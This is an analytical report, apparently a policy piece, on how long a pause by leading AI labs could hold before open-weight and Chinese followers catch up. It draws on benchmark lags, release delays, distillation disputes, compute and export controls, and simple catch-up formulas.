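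The new tests also show which skills the followers lack. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks. But on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research workflows, it scored 34%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Most of the open-weight models in that comparison scored below 10%. If a pause is meant to keep AI from taking over research, the followers are probably further away than their average scores imply.

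Amazon is the furthest behind of the three American followers, judging by its open-weight model Ergo. Raschka found that Ergo reached a level on the Progress Index that Fable 5 had reached about six months earlier, which puts Amazon about three months behind Moonshot AI.

### How membership limits a pause

However many developers join a pause, the nearest one outside it sets the limit. The table applies that rule to four possible memberships, using backward-looking lags from November and December 2026:

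| Who stops | Nearest outsider | Lag of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | OpenAI | 3 weeks at most |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Moonshot AI, with Meta close behind | 3 to 5 months |
| All American companies | Moonshot AI | 3 to 5 months |
| American and Chinese companies | Probably Mistral | No recent estimate |

The three-month figure for Moonshot AI comes from Raschka. The upper end of the range accounts for the ECI, which placed the earlier Kimi K3 about two months further behind than the Progress Index did.

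By these figures, a pause could last much longer if OpenAI and Google joined Anthropic. Adding the other American companies would gain no more time, because the closest developer outside the pause would already be Moonshot AI. This would not have been true in early September, when Meta and xAI both ranked above Moonshot AI. The other American companies are still worth including, because a large one left out could do what Google did in the autumn.

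Google's rise is also a reason not to base an agreement on a fixed list of companies. A pause among the three top-ranked labs in early September would have covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta but left Google free to continue. By mid-November, Google had a model that scored higher than anything those three had released by early September. A rule based on computing power or test scores would have covered Google without anyone having to predict its next model.

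The last row of the table is the most uncertain. Artificial Analysis compares Fable 5.2 with models from 15 other developers, and the French company Mistral is the only one that is neither American nor Chinese. scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has not yet shown meaningful interest in doing so. The only figure with a date for Mistral is an old one from 2024, when it matched GPT-4 on a science test after 13 months.

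Outsiders could catch up sooner than Mistral's own lag suggests, because they don't have to start from their own models. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and continue training it. Z.ai's progress from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 came entirely from further training of an existing model, so this route can produce large gains in at least one dangerous skill. If American and Chinese companies stopped together, outsiders would begin three to five months behind the frontier, with whatever computing power and staff they had. Moonshot AI cannot withdraw the weights it has already published, but an agreement that also barred publishing new ones would keep outsiders from getting a better model to start from.

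### How long labs hold models before release

All the lags so far are measured from the day a leading model became available outside its lab, so they leave out the time when only the lab could use it. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, according to its system card, which scaling01 cites. The public didn't get a model of the same class until Fable 5 in June.

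Kimi K3.1 Pro probably reached that level of general capability by 23 October. The length of the lead depends on which of Anthropic's three dates starts the clock:

| Starting point | Date in 2026 | Months until Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside Anthropic | 24 February | 7.9 |
| Release to selected organisations | 7 April | 6.5 |
| General release of Fable 5 | 9 June | 4.5 |

A comparison of public models would have missed the first three and a half months of Anthropic's lead. scaling01 cautions that the version employees had in February may not have been the one Anthropic launched in April. If Anthropic improved the model in between, its lead at the launched version's level of capability began somewhat later than 24 February.

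Earlier models had similar delays. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Mythos Preview was finished in mid-February, which would put Fable 5's release about 114 days later. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it 117 days later. Kimi K2.5 matched the released o3 nine months after that release. If the version OpenAI announced was already as good, Kimi K2.5 was actually 13 months behind.

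Followers also take time to release what they have trained, and that offsets part of the leader's delay:

lag between finished models = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

The public lag between Fable 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 4.5 months, and Anthropic took about 3.5 months to release Fable 5 after finishing it. If Moonshot AI took one month to release its model, the lag between the finished models was 4.5 + 3.5 − 1, or about 7 months. If Moonshot AI took as long as Anthropic, the two delays cancel and the lag between the finished models was also 4.5 months.

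Nobody outside Moonshot AI knows which it was. Trailing developers publish release dates but rarely say when training ended. Mowshowitz believed DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was usable. scaling01 thinks American labs test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese labs do, and that this could add a month to the gap. If that guess is the low end and Anthropic's full delay is the high end, published figures understate the American lead over Chinese developers by one to three and a half months.

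Followers could appear to be catching up faster only because American labs now test their models for longer before release and Chinese labs don't. Cloutier and colleagues reject this explanation because the leaders' delay was longer in the past, and the dates support them. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 14 months after GPT-4's release and 21 months after OpenAI finished training it. Mythos Preview's lead, also counted from the end of training, lasted about eight months. Neither the 21 months nor the eight subtracts the follower's own delay before release, but DeepSeek would have needed to hold V2 back for more than a year to account for the difference.

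Anthropic's and OpenAI's release delays are longer than the public lag between the two labs. A three-week gap in November is therefore little evidence of which lab had the better unreleased model, and a lab that paused alone could already be behind. In July, scaling01 suspected that both labs were holding back finished models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, because of legal uncertainty. Both models came out within about seven weeks, which is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't prove it.

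The pace of releases gives a rough idea of how many unreleased models the leading labs have. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic together have recently released a model every 51 days on average. If each model took as long to come out as Fable 5 did, the two labs would have about two newer models in use internally whenever they released one. During a pause on training, followers would then have to catch up to the best of those models, and the membership table's lags for Chinese outsiders would be too short. The correction is probably smaller for Meta or xAI. scaling01 reports that in July both were working on models of about 10 trillion parameters, so their public scores may also understate their capabilities.

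Chinese developers may also start to hold models back. In December 2026, EconoTimes reported on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sets three tiers for model releases, based on how a model compares with the best open-weight model and with the global frontier. If the document is genuine, DeepSeek's strongest models could stay unreleased for longer, and anyone relying on public scores during a pause would learn late that DeepSeek had caught up. A gap in releases can also mean that a model isn't finished. EconoTimes reported in November that Z.ai might not launch GLM-5.5 until 2027 because of American limits on computing power. Outsiders would struggle to tell that kind of delay from a decision to keep a finished model private.

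## Why followers stay close, and whether they would slow if the leaders stopped

How long a paused leader stays ahead depends on how fast its followers keep improving, and some of that speed comes from the leaders. Followers copy the leaders' methods, hire people who have worked for them and train on their models' answers. They also have their own chips and researchers, which they would keep if every leading lab stopped.

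### Computing power

Followers have much less computing power than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, combined. OpenAI's advantage was larger still, according to Epoch AI. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that Moonshot AI's researchers were shocked when he joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand high-end chips.

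In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert calls it surprising that the closed labs' lead had not grown in line with their large advantage in compute. He offers two partial explanations in his article on Kimi K3. Chinese labs had fewer customers to serve until recently, so more of their chips could go to training. They also mostly aim at things someone else has already built, which takes fewer resources than inventing them. But catching up still takes a lot of research. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

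Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, judges each possible remedy for the followers' shortage of compute by whether it helps them more than the leaders. If a new algorithm makes both sides twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold. Inventing new methods does poorly by this standard because, although DeepSeek has devised notable ones, modern transformers (the design behind today's language models) and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI. Some inventions, including the transformer, also save more compute at larger scale, which favours the labs with the most chips. Ho concludes that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier.

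Ho's standard assumes that the leaders keep improving, in which case a gap in compute could keep a follower behind indefinitely. In a pause, the gap only delays the follower, which has to reach a fixed level and gets closer with every gain in efficiency, even one the leader could also have used. Three improvements the size of the 2.5-fold gain that Moonshot AI reports for Kimi K3 would together raise efficiency more than 15-fold, enough to offset a tenfold shortage of compute without more chips.

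### Copied methods and people who change jobs

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how close a follower can get to a leader's result when that result stays fixed. DeepMind at first revealed only an outline of its method. A small academic team used it to build RoseTTAFold, its own version, within seven months. DeepMind published its full paper on the same day as the team's, too late to help them. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold scored 80% to AlphaFold 2's 90% on a measure of how well the predicted shapes matched the real ones, with about half the compute.

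Reasoning models spread in a similar way, with several labs, including DeepSeek, releasing their own within months of OpenAI's o1. Ho suggests that a breakthrough helps other labs partly by showing them that it is possible, so they put their effort into repeating it. During a pause, those labs would still know what had been shown to be possible.

But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a new training run. In a race, the leaders use those months to pull further ahead. Ho also points out that leaders copy followers, especially those that publish their models, and doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. One estimate from economics supports that doubt, finding that a firm's market value rises by only 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%.

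Much of what the leading labs know has never appeared in a paper. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that an algorithmic secret can be as short as a sentence. Researchers often take such secrets with them when they change employers.

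Higher pay currently draws researchers to the leading labs. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. After adjusting for purchasing power, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

A pause would cut off new ideas from the leaders, but followers would need those mainly to go beyond the leaders' last model. Some of the methods that produced that model are already public, and people who might change jobs know others. A pause could even make job changes spread these methods faster, because researchers who want to build stronger models would have a reason to leave a lab that had stopped for one that hadn't.

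### What distillation can transfer

Followers mostly use distillation early in post-training, during supervised fine-tuning, when their model learns to predict a stronger model's saved answers. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, comes later. Followers can also use a stronger model to remove errors from their training data or grade their own model's attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS.

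DeepSeek's own experiment shows both the power of the method and its limits. It used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models to imitate R1. Epoch AI gives the results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
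| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH, a set of competition problems. On GPQA it scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The compute saved by distillation therefore depends heavily on the test. Ho estimates that the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute for their GPQA scores and at least hundreds of times less for their MATH scores.

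Ho distrusts figures from single benchmarks and also looks for models that kept a broad range of skills. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's small models, which Ho treats as distilled from its large ones, are also nearly as popular as the large ones; people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several times over, but probably not tenfold.

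How much a model gains from training on a leading model's worked solutions depends on the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this in controlled experiments on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Trained only on questions and final answers, the model solved 3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Trained on worked solutions from GPT, Claude or Gemini models, it solved 52% to 55%. On the harder MATH problems, the worked solutions raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

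*PassNet* (2026) tested how well models write code that makes neural networks run faster. An open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 0.139, while the frontier score was 0.410. Training on about 3,900 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts raised the Qwen model's score to 0.371, closing 86% of the gap. A follower can apparently close most of a lead in one narrow skill with a few thousand good examples, provided its model is already strong enough to learn from them.

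Neither experiment measures how much distillation contributed to a flagship model such as Kimi K3. CNAS explains that measuring this would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the developers have. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models do better on programming benchmarks than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that programming is easier to distil or that their developers cared more about it.

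### The accusations against Chinese labs

The most detailed public accusation came on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* said that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the labs had concentrated on programming, tool use and agent tasks.

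Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs bought it through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic traced the traffic through network addresses and other account data. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. In the same statement, it argued for export controls on chips, a policy it had long supported.

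The American government took up the accusation in April, when a White House memo described industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, mostly in China. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies, including Alibaba and Z.ai, and wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot AI of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

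In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, also signed by Meta and Microsoft, that defended distillation as an essential and widespread technique. The signatories asked policymakers to deal with unlawful extraction through narrow legal and commercial rules, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

### How much Kimi K3 owed to distillation

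The agencies claim in their advisory that Moonshot AI extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot AI employee, had already mocked the idea in July, writing that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, which would have left 15 days to train a frontier model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him alongside experts who saw no evidence for the agencies' claim.

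Xian's dates leave out Fable 5's first release on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot AI announced K3. That is still too short to pre-train a model of K3's size, if a large run takes about three months, but it is long enough to collect Fable 5's answers and use them in the last stages of post-training. So the dates limit what Moonshot AI could have gained from Fable 5, but don't rule out that it used the model. They also don't limit what Moonshot AI could have gained from older Claude models, which Anthropic says it had been querying before February.

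Lambert thinks distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". He made his fullest argument in February, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He estimated that the three labs had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, since the comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. But it is less than 3% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3, and MiniMax and Moonshot AI collected nearly all of the Claude tokens.

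Lambert called DeepSeek's share negligible, which is debatable by volume. At his upper figure of 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 3.75 billion tokens, about as much as it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. But DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers and to rewrite replies to politically sensitive questions, so only some of the material would have taught its models to reason.

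Lambert mainly argues that reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability, and that a model has to do most of that learning from its own attempts. Answers from a stronger model help it get started, especially in a field that is new to the developer. After that, the developer needs good practice problems, reliable grading and a lot of compute. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

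Beren (2026) agrees in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, and thinks losing access to American models wouldn't greatly hamper Chinese labs. They could pay human experts to write worked solutions, as Western labs do, although that is slower and much more expensive. They could also start reinforcement learning without worked solutions, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

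CNAS answers that companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to go to so much trouble for something that didn't help them. It also notes that China has few firms that sell expert-written training data, so the substitute Beren describes may not be ready. Lambert has heard that such an industry is emerging there, but it is far behind the American one.

Most of these people and companies have a stake in the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the labs they accuse, Nvidia sells chips to companies on both sides, and Lambert promotes open models. Toner has less commercial interest, and thinks distillation helps Chinese developers but is probably not the main reason they stay close.

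That is probably right for flagship models. Ho's several-fold saving comes mostly from small models learning from larger ones, while Kimi K3 is very large and needed an enormous amount of its own training. Recent history also counts against heavy dependence. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, earlier in 2026, that he expected the gap to grow, partly because agents were harder to distil. The environments where an agent practises its skills stay inside the lab, and a follower can't recover them from the agent's answers. By July he thought the gap had shrunk, so followers evidently had other ways to improve.

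### Distillation from a model that has stopped improving

If a leader pauses but keeps selling its best model, followers can keep learning from that model through distillation until they have roughly caught up. Distillation would stop helping only when they tried to surpass it. To deny them that help during the pause, the leader would have to withdraw the model or never release it widely.

After a withdrawal, followers would still have the answers they had already saved. They could also learn from one another, since a Chinese lab that has learned a skill from Claude can pass it on through an open-weight model. Some Western labs already learn from Chinese models. The American company Thinking Machines used answers from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The newsletter article *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months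 Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, from AI Proem, reports a more direct route described by people in the Chinese industry, in which DeepSeek supplies a strong base model and other labs close the remaining gap through post-training.

Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill?* predicts that a complete cut-off from distillation would be a temporary setback for some labs. Independent labs would suffer most, because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products. Moonshot AI is an independent lab and currently the closest Chinese follower, so a cut-off could slow the company that limits how long an American pause could last. Nobody has estimated the delay in months. It would be a few months at most if practitioners like Lambert and Beren are right, but it could be much longer if the American agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese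 development.

### Chips, money and stolen weights

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which slows Chinese followers whether or not the leaders are pausing. Ho expects the gap between American and Chinese AI not to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while Chinese chip production lags. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening. Ho is much less sure about the period beyond three years, since China could catch up in making chips.

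Chinese labs can get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad. In July, the White House alleged that Moonshot AI had improperly used Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). During a pause, followers would move more slowly if enforcement tightened and faster if the rules loosened. The controls also affect distillation, because a lab needs chips to train on the answers it collects.

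A pause in training by American labs would not affect Chinese chip factories. It could make chips easier to get for followers not subject to export controls, if the paused labs bought fewer chips or rented out spare capacity. Followers would gain nothing if the paused labs instead used their chips to serve customers or do safety research.

Money could limit followers sooner than chips do. In mid-2026, Lambert expected Chinese open-weight labs to have trouble raising funds as early as that year, with effects on their models three to nine months later. A pause could make fundraising easier or harder. A follower about to own the best model on the market would attract investors, but some might see the leaders' decision to stop as a warning about the whole industry.

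Theft could end a lead far more quickly than any of these. A leading model's weights probably fit in several terabytes, and a thief who copied them would have the model's abilities without the months of research and training. Toner lists several thefts from the AI industry. In 2023 a hacker took information about OpenAI's methods from its internal messages. An American court convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing confidential material from Google, much of it about chips. In April, hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading labs.

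None of those cases involved the weights of a leading model. But during a pause, the same model would remain the most valuable target for months, which would give thieves more time to steal it. To keep its lead, a lab would therefore have to protect the weights at least as well as it did before the pause.

### When AI speeds up the leaders' own research

So far the leaders' work has mostly helped followers keep up. AI that does AI research could instead help the leaders pull ahead, because they have the strongest models and the most chips to run them on. Epoch AI's Ho points out that this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, Ho judged the benefit to the leaders "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected it to grow within a few years. The best models have become much stronger since then,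 so the benefit is probably larger already.

Unreleased models add to this advantage. A lab that uses its newest model internally for months before release gets research help that no follower can buy, and outsiders can't see how much this speeds up the lab's work. Toner wants companies to disclose how they use AI internally and how far they have automated their own research.

Customers give the leaders another advantage. Lambert argues that training increasingly depends on real tasks, such as those people give to Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and that closed labs could learn directly from this use. He considers this the first clear technical area where closed labs could pull away from open-weight developers.

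When a leader stops, its lead no longer grows, but followers still need time to close the existing gap. Suppose a leader and a follower would each gain 2 points a month without AI help, and AI help raises the leader's pace to 3. After six months the leader is 6 points further ahead. If it then stops, the follower needs three extra months to cover those 6 points, or less if AI has begun to speed up the follower's research too.

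Followers are already trying to use AI models in their research. According to CNAS, MiniMax claims that M2.7 was the company's first model to assist in its own training. A follower can also download the best open-weight model from a competitor, and it may be able to use the paused leaders' models if they keep selling access.

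## How a lag converts into pause length

A follower that is six months behind may take more than six months to catch up after the leader stops, because it could slow down once it has less to copy. If the leader only slows down, catching up takes longer still, because the leader keeps advancing. Simple arithmetic shows how much each effect adds to the catch-up time.

### A formula for the time to parity

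Measure capability in months of normal frontier progress, so that a leader at its usual pace gains one month of progress per month. The length of a pause or slowdown then depends on three quantities:

- L is how far the follower trails the leader, in months of progress.
- s is the leader's new speed as a fraction of its normal speed. It is 0 in a full pause and 0.5 at half speed.
- d is the share of the leader's lost speed that the follower loses too. It is 0 if the follower carries on as before and 1 if it slows as much as the leader does.

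Suppose the follower normally keeps pace with the leader. When the leader gives up 1 − s of its speed, the follower gives up d(1 − s) and moves at 1 − d(1 − s). The gap closes at the difference between the two speeds:

1 − d(1 − s) − s = (1 − s)(1 − d)

Dividing the gap by this closing speed gives t, the number of months until the two are level:

t = L / ((1 − s)(1 − d))

For a follower six months behind, the results are:

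| Leader's speed | Months to parity if d = 0 | Months to parity if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 6 | 12 |
| Half speed | 12 | 24 |
| Three-quarter speed | 24 | 48 |

A gentle slowdown lasts much longer than a full pause, but it doesn't delay the frontier any more. In t months, the leader makes st months of progress instead of t, so it ends up (1 − s)t months behind where it would have been. Putting in the formula for t gives:

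delay = L / (1 − d)

The total delay does not depend on the leader's speed. With L = 6 and d = 0.5, the frontier is delayed by 12 months in every row of the table. In a full pause, the leader stays at one capability level for all 12 months. At half speed, the delay is spread over two years, during which the leader still makes a year's worth of progress.

Uncertainty about d matters at least as much as uncertainty about L. Recent measurements of L mostly fall between three and eight months, so a full pause could last three to eight months if d is 0, or six to 16 months if d is 0.5. If d were 0.75, a six-month lag would allow a two-year pause. The evidence on distillation and copied methods is too weak to show where in that range d falls.

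*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from American models and algorithms. A six-month lead that lasts 12 months means d = 0.5. For a four-month lead, d would be about 0.67, and for an eight-month lead, about 0.33. The group also thinks China might follow an American slowdown because it wants safe development too. That would push d towards 1, and the lead would then last for as long as both sides held back.

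### The same estimate in benchmark points

L equals the backward-looking lag only if the frontier has been moving at its normal pace. After a jump like the one in April 2026, a better estimate of L is the score gap divided by the points the follower gains per year.

Epoch AI's average gap for early 2026 was 8 ECI points. In July, scaling01 estimated how fast individual labs had been climbing the same index:

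| Lab | ECI points gained a year | Months to gain 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25.0 | 3.8 |
| Anthropic, leaving out Mythos Preview | 18.1 | 5.3 |
| Z.ai | 16.2 | 5.9 |
| OpenAI | 14.3 | 6.7 |
| Moonshot AI | 13.8 | 7.0 |

If the leaders had stopped with an 8-point lead, Z.ai or Moonshot AI would have needed six to seven months to close it at its recent pace. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which gives a range of five to ten months. At half that pace, the central estimate would have been 12 to 14 months.

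The date a pause starts also matters. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, the model was about 6.5 points below the best public model, a gap Moonshot AI would close in less than six months at its pace. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had widened the gap to 10.5 points, or nine months. Nine months is probably too long, because Moonshot AI released a stronger model seven weeks later and must already have been working on it.

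The growth rates are also relevant to the assumption that followers normally keep pace. Even leaving out Mythos Preview, Moonshot AI gained points only about three-quarters as fast as Anthropic. If those rates lasted, Anthropic could slow by nearly a quarter without Moonshot AI gaining on it. OpenAI had no such margin, because it was climbing only slightly faster than Moonshot AI and more slowly than Z.ai. Each trend depends on a handful of releases, so one strong model can change it considerably, as Anthropic's rates with and without Mythos Preview show.

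Both versions of the calculation assume that progress is equally hard at every level, so a follower gains the next 8 points as easily as the last 8. They also use public scores without adjustment, so they don't account for unreleased models or stolen weights.

### When there is less and less to copy

The least realistic part of the formula is the constant d. A follower can learn a lot from a leader far ahead of it and very little from one it has almost caught. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of AI agreements between countries, therefore splits the follower's speed into two parts:

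follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the remaining gap, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. After the leader stops, the gap shrinks and copying contributes less and less. The follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

G₀ is the gap when the leader stops, and u is the ratio of copying to own research at that moment.

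A follower that is six months behind and gets 80% of its speed from copying would start at full speed and close about four of the six months in the first half-year. The last two would take another half-year, because its speed would fall to a fifth of the original by the end. The total is 12 months, the same as in the simple formula with d = 0.5, although here the follower barely slows at first and then slows a great deal. An outside observer who saw it closing fast in the early months would expect it to catch up much sooner than it does.

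Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project, so it doesn't independently support the group's estimate. Gan calculated that the figure implies copying accounts for 80% of the follower's progress if the lead is six months, 94% if it is four months and 58% if it is eight. Those shares look high for the makers of flagship models, given how much of the models' training practitioners attribute to the developers' own reinforcement learning. If copying matters less, the lead is shorter. In a fuller version of the model, where growing computing power and better AI speed up research, a follower with as much computing power as the leader and no need to copy closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

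Fading copies also change the result for slowdowns. In the simple formula, a leader that slows down is always caught eventually unless d is 1. In Gan's model, a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research is never caught, because it keeps producing something new that the follower has yet to copy. In the example, a fifth of normal speed would be enough. The lead still shrinks, which leaves less time for a later emergency pause. At half speed, the lead falls from six months towards about 2.2 months and levels off, and a full pause begun at that point would last less than seven months before the follower caught up, instead of 12.

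Making copying harder lengthens the pause by less than copying's large share of the follower's progress suggests. In the fuller model, halving the rate of copying extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5. The follower needs its own research to close the last part of the gap however fast it copies, so both measures are worth having.

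If both sides keep adding chips during a joint pause, the capability gap stays the same, but the follower becomes able to close it faster. Assuming computing power doubles every six months, a follower that secretly resumed work after a year-long pause would need 8.6 months to reach the leader's level instead of 12. After a two-year pause, it would need only 5.7 months. This catch-up time would shrink more slowly under an agreement that also limited new chips.

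### Parity and danger

Catching up with the leader matters most if the leader has stopped at a dangerous level. The time available then ends when another developer matches the leader's dangerous skill. For Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, that took five months.

If the leaders stop before they reach the dangerous level, followers have further to go. Let m be the distance from the leaders' position to the danger, again in months of normal progress. After a full pause begins, a follower reaches the dangerous level in:

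(L + m) / (1 − d)

If the follower is six months behind and the leaders are three months short of the dangerous level (m = 3), the follower reaches that level in nine months if d is 0 and 18 months if d is 0.5. If the leaders are already two months past it (m = −2), the follower needs only four months if d is 0 and eight if d is 0.5.

The margin may add more time than the formula implies, because a follower that has passed the paused leader has nobody left to copy. In the example based on Gan's model, the follower would then move at a fifth of its normal speed and take about 15 months to make the last three months' worth of progress. Growing computing power and help from AI would shorten that time considerably.

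Stopping early therefore gives the world more time before anyone reaches the dangerous level, but it doesn't keep the leader ahead for longer. With d = 0, the follower in the example takes the lead after six months and reaches the dangerous level three months later. A company or government that cares mainly about staying ahead will still resume work before the follower catches up.

*AI breakout time* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes setting the level of an international pause by how long it would take to get from that level to dangerous AI. It follows the example of the former nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The pause would permit only models from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach gravely dangerous AI, such as systems that can improve themselves without human help. The author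 wants a margin that long because estimates are poor, and a planned three years might turn out to be one.

By the author's estimates, the world had already passed that point in September 2026. Fully self-improving AI was one to two years away at the current pace, so the post suggests destroying the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's most capable models. Destroying them would set AI back only to the level of the best open-weight models, which the author placed six to eight months behind. Fully self-improving AI would then be about one and a half to two and two-thirds years away. The rest of the margin would have to come from limits on chips, which the post also proposes.

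### Why a month of lead holds more progress later

A six-month lag is a larger gap in capability when research is moving faster. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives one sign that research has been speeding up. In surveys, Anthropic employees estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast at first and four times as fast seven months later. The group suspects that employees overestimate the benefit, but notes that a constant bias wouldn't explain the rise.

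Gan's model shows how large the effect could become. It covers the range of capabilities from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field, and assumes that crossing this range takes 18 months at full speed. The first half takes about 15 months and the second half takes three. The leader covers about a tenth of the range in the first six months and about 70% in the last six. A six-month lag therefore means a capability gap about seven times as large at the end as near the start.

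The larger distance doesn't necessarily make the pause longer. If the follower repeats the leader's path six months late, including its acceleration, it catches up six months after the leader stops. The pause lasts longer if AI has sped up the leader's research more than the follower's. For example, if AI has tripled only the leader's speed, the follower would need 18 months to match the leader's latest six months of progress.

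The AI Futures Project argues for saving most of a slowdown for this late period, when the danger is greater and extra time is more useful because researchers would have more capable AI to help with safety work. A fixed cap on research computing power instead adds most of its time at lower capability levels. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lets a leader delay each capability milestone past its full-speed date by no more than the time a rival needs to catch up, which the paper takes to be about a year. This limit fits the AI Futures Project's argument, since a leader could run at full speed through the early levels and use the whole year near the end.

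Saving the lead is also risky. A government may change its mind before the dangerous stage arrives, or recognise that stage only after it has passed. The AI Futures Project adds that slowing early may not use up much of the lead if security is poor but improving, because a leader that races ahead could have its best model stolen. Securing its systems first might give it a longer lead at the dangerous stage.

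### How a lead affects safety in a race

The pause formula assumes that the leader has decided to slow down. Economists and philosophers have used game theory to study when a leader would slow down. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

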